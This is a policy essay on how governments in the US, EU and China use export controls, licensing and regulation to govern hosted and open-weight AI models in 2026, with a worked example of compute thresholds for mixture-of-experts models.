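Anthropic was not publishing the weights of Mythos 5 or Fable 5, so the US order mainly affected people who used the models as a service. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), the company said it had to suspend access for foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States". It couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers, including Americans. Lawfare, a national security law website, reports that officials worried about a possible jailbreak of the models' safeguards against hacking.

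The government did not announce the order, so Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) initially had to rely on Anthropic's description of it. The text became public within days. Commerce later authorised access for specific trusted partners, and on 30 June it withdrew the licence requirement. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Lutnick's second letter, under which a licence was "no longer required for the export, reexport, or in-country transfer" of the models.

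The 18 days show how much control a government has over a model whose weights stay with one company. One letter was enough to cut off users around the world, and another allowed the company to restore access. This would not have been possible if Anthropic had published the weights. The measure was crude, though, and foreign customers learned that Washington could cut them off without notice. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to consider whether they need a way to check users' nationality.

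Z.AI released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised that any business could download it and run it on its own hardware. The company must have prepared the model well before the order, but the timing strengthened its pitch. GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models, so it did not replace what Anthropic's customers had lost, although American officials could not switch it off.

The order's legal basis is uncertain, because a customer who asks Claude a question receives an answer, not the model. The Commerce Department had long held that using software on someone else's server was not in itself an export of that software. Commerce withdrew the order after 18 days, so no court had to decide whether the new interpretation was right.

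### Where export controls can still work

In September, Khawam (2026) argued in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that governments can still use export controls at the right chokepoints. The June order used one of these, the hosted service. The chips needed to train and run large models are another, because they are physical and few companies make them. On 16 November, the Commerce Department released an interim rule on remote access by Chinese companies, according to CNAS. Remote access lets a company use chips in another country without importing them.

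Chip controls can slow the development of the next dangerous open model, but they do little about existing ones, especially models small enough to run on a single processor. An August article in Just Security makes a similar argument about AI in general. It argues that although export controls can gain time, they are unlikely to succeed once developers all over the world are adapting and sharing models.

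The government could also require developers to get a licence before they first publish a model, since no rule can keep the weights private afterwards. This would mean narrowing the exclusion for published technology. As a precedent, the regulations already require people to notify the government before publishing certain kinds of encryption software. Just Security objects that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, which would end open access, and that export controls do little about misuse inside the United States. Both objections are sound for ordinary models but less persuasive for a model that could help to kill many people, where the purpose of the rule would be to end open access.

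Requiring a licence to publish could also violate the constitutional right to free speech. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that prevented him from publishing encryption code. A federal appeals court ruled in 1999 that his source code was protected speech and that the government could not make him get a licence before publishing it. The court later withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before a final decision. A developer could argue that weights deserve the same protection.

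The usual reply is that programmers read source code to learn each other's ideas, whereas nobody reads billions of weights. Courts have given governments more freedom to regulate what code does than what it expresses, and a rule about a model's ability to attack computers would concern what the model does. This reply seems fairly strong for a checkpoint but is much weaker for an architecture or a paper about training methods, which people do read. MITRE's advice to limit the release of algorithms would therefore be harder to turn into law than its advice about checkpoints. Courts have not yet settled the question for weights.

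### American policy on open models

The US government's most detailed study of open weights advised against restricting them. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on technology policy, found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for future models. It recommended that the government collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set in advance, and prepare to act if the risks grew. Its advice against restrictions depends on officials monitoring the risks continuously.

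The ENFORCE Act, a 2024 bill that did not become law, would have strengthened the Commerce Department's power to control AI exports. Just Security warned that it could effectively prohibit American developers from releasing open weights. Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, cited the reports about Llama and the Chinese military in support of the bill.

Official attention has since moved to Chinese models. In August 2026, Rogin and Frankel found in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI* that most American officials considered these models a threat but disagreed about what to do. Chinese models, most of them open, accounted for nearly 60% of tokens on OpenRouter, almost three times their share in January. Some officials wanted to restrict American companies' access to these models. According to Tech Policy Press, officials had suggested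 such restrictions in retaliation for the alleged distillation of American models.

Export controls are poorly suited to restricting foreign models, because they govern what leaves the United States and not what Americans download. The government has other powers over foreign technology. In 2024 it banned Kaspersky from selling antivirus software in the country or updating it, though customers could legally keep using the copies they had. A similar ban on a Chinese model could stop American cloud companies from offering it, but would affect existing copies even less than the Kaspersky ban did, since a model keeps working without updates.

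The administration was also planning to review the most capable models before their release, but would reportedly exempt open ones. Tech Policy Press opposes banning open models but argues that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level. The exemption is especially hard to justify for a review before release, because no one can make an open model private afterward.

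### The European Union's partial exemption

The EU's AI Act doesn't require permission to publish a model. It places duties on anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, such as writing technical documentation and giving information to companies that build on the model. Developers are exempt from these two duties if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and usage information. They still have to respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data.

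They lose the exemption if the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the 2025 American threshold, and the Commission can also designate other models. Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on.

The duty to secure a model is hard to reconcile with open release. The code of practice that many developers follow to comply with the Act waives its security commitments for any model less capable than one already available for download. This makes sense for preventing theft, but each stronger open model can then reduce the number of closed models that must be protected, much as it would have under the American rule.

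The developer of an open model above the threshold could still breach the Act by doing nothing about serious risks. A developer that relied on refusals would have trouble showing that it had reduced those risks, because people can easily remove refusals. The Act may therefore discourage some open releases without explicitly banning them.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, test models and fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Such an order could end access to a closed model across the EU, but for an open model it would affect only the official page and the copies on hosting sites.

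### China's commitment to openness and control

China's government promotes open models more strongly than any other government does, but in 2026 it began planning limits on them. In July its commerce ministry met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI to discuss restricting overseas access to their most advanced models, as The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reports. The government was concerned about national security and American models such as Mythos. CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) adds that the options went as far as barring public release.

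Nine days after the report of these talks, President Xi Jinping gave a speech in Shanghai encouraging countries to embrace open-source AI. Xi also called for AI to remain secure and controllable, so Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, disagrees with the many people who took the speech as a promise that Chinese models would stay open. Chinese policy has long treated development and security as equally important, and Webster thinks the government has not decided how to balance them for open weights.

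Releasing model weights openly has brought Chinese developers users around the world, and it lets other people supply the computers to run their models. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, say this compensates for a shortage of computing power, which leading Chinese founders estimate leaves China roughly two years behind the United States. Cheung and Wang expect a three-tier system in which developers would release basic models freely, submit the most advanced ones for a security review, and keep the most sensitive ones inside China.

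Webster doubts that fear of political dissent will lead to a crackdown, because the best models need expensive hardware and the authorities already watch the platforms a dissident would need to reach people. He considers cyberattacks on Chinese interests a more likely reason. He also infers that officials did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk, since they could have stopped the developers from releasing them.

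### The Chinese draft of October 2026

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the country's list of prohibited and restricted exports. The draft would prohibit the export of six of them and require a licence for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026) by the Beijing law firm JT&N.

For large models, a licence would be necessary to export the weights, important checkpoints, source code, architecture or training methods. This is close to the list of artifacts in MITRE's advice. According to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a model would qualify if it met any one of three conditions:

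- Its training took at least 10^26 operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks in the global top ten for certain capabilities at the time of export.

The second condition matters most at present. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that no released Chinese model was thought to have reached 10^26 operations by October. The largest Chinese training runs used about a fifth of that, which is twice the EU's threshold. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, had more than 2 trillion parameters.

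A model can be very large without needing much training compute because many developers use a design called a mixture of experts, in which the model uses only some of its parameters for each token. A common approximation for training compute is:

**operations = 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens**

Suppose two models each have 2 trillion parameters and train on 20 trillion tokens.

| Design | Parameters used per token | Training operations | Over the EU's 10^25? | Over 10^26? | At least 2 trillion parameters? |
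|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses all its parameters | 2 trillion | 2.4 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mixture of experts | 100 billion | 1.2 × 10^25 | Yes | No | Yes |

A rule based only on 10^26 operations would miss the second model. A rule based on size would catch both, but ChinaTalk points out that a developer could avoid it by designing a model with slightly fewer than 2 trillion parameters. Neither number directly measures whether a model is dangerous. The top-ten condition comes closer to measuring capability, but it is vague because the draft names no ranking organisation and also counts popularity and training efficiency, among other things. Like the American rule of 2025, this condition depends on what other models exist, so a model could need a licence one month and not the next.

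ChinaTalk considers this part of the draft mainly a way to protect intellectual property. The ministries have previously used the list for industries where China has an advantage, such as rare earths. A Chinese licence requirement for weights is therefore not good evidence that officials consider the model dangerous.

### What the draft would mean for open release

The draft does not clearly threaten open models in general. The controls would not cover technology that is already public, for example through an open-source release. The ministry also promises automatic licences for open-sourcing restricted AI technology, so in most cases developers could export as soon as they report (statement reproduced in IT之家, *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术*, 2026).

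In *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, Colville asks whether automatic licences would be mere paperwork or a new means of control. In trade law, a government normally has to grant an automatic licence to anyone who files a proper application. But developers would have to tell officials about a release in advance, which would give them a chance to object. The United States has no comparable requirement for an ordinary open model.

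The ministry also says a company would not need a licence to let foreign customers use a restricted model through an app or paid service. It would need one to place the weights on servers abroad, though companies that use their own overseas cloud could get it automatically. The American order of June instead treated a foreigner's use of a hosted model as an export. China's version is better aimed at keeping control of the weights, but it does nothing about misuse or distillation through the service.

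The strictest entry would ban the export of AI that generates malicious code and alters that code to evade detection, if the AI passes set thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. Akin says the automatic licences are available only for restricted technologies, not prohibited ones, so a developer couldn't use one to publish a model covered by this entry. Of all the government rules here, this one comes closest to banning the open release of a model based on its capabilities. The ministry's statement on paid services mentions only restricted models, so it is unclear whether a developer could still sell access to a prohibited model abroad.

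In an October paper, *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, CNAS called the draft a potential shift in Beijing's longtime embrace of open weights. The draft had not yet taken effect. The public could comment until 15 November, and Akin wrote on 20 November that the scope of the controls was still unsettled. ChinaTalk notes that developers have a reason to publish models before the rules are final, since those models would already be in the public domain.

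A registration requirement took effect immediately. Until the final list is in force, companies have to register before exporting any technology in the draft, including by licensing weights to users abroad, and must also register exports they had begun but not finished. ChinaTalk knows of no earlier revision that came with such a requirement and thinks the government wants better information before deciding what to license. By 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered, then published models and licensed them abroad, according to a state-media account in etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026). That suggests the process can be quick, but the account was meant to reassure companies and describes only two successes.

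### How Chinese developers have responded

In November, Ding and Anderson reported in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent had reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model before release, and that Moonshot had done much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Once the weights are public, people can undo trained refusals far more easily than the filtering of training data, so how long such changes last depends on the method.

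In August, before publishing the weights of GLM-5.3, Z.AI carried out security reviews and told organisations about weaknesses in their systems. This gave some defenders time to fix them. Anthropic gave selected organisations a somewhat similar head start with Mythos Preview, but Z.AI then made its model available to attackers too.

Alibaba went furthest, introducing its newest flagship Qwen model without the weights. This looks like a retreat from July, when it said it would publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max, according to Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese*. However, Alibaba had also kept earlier Max models closed, and publishing an expensive model lets competitors sell it more cheaply. An April analysis, cited in The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, found that some Chinese developers were already keeping their latest weights private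 six months before the draft, and predicted that training costs would push more of them to do so.

The companies also had security reasons. In October researchers at the security firm CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. Officials, customers and shareholders may therefore all have wanted the same thing. A developer that withholds its weights for commercial reasons can easily describe the decision as a safety measure.
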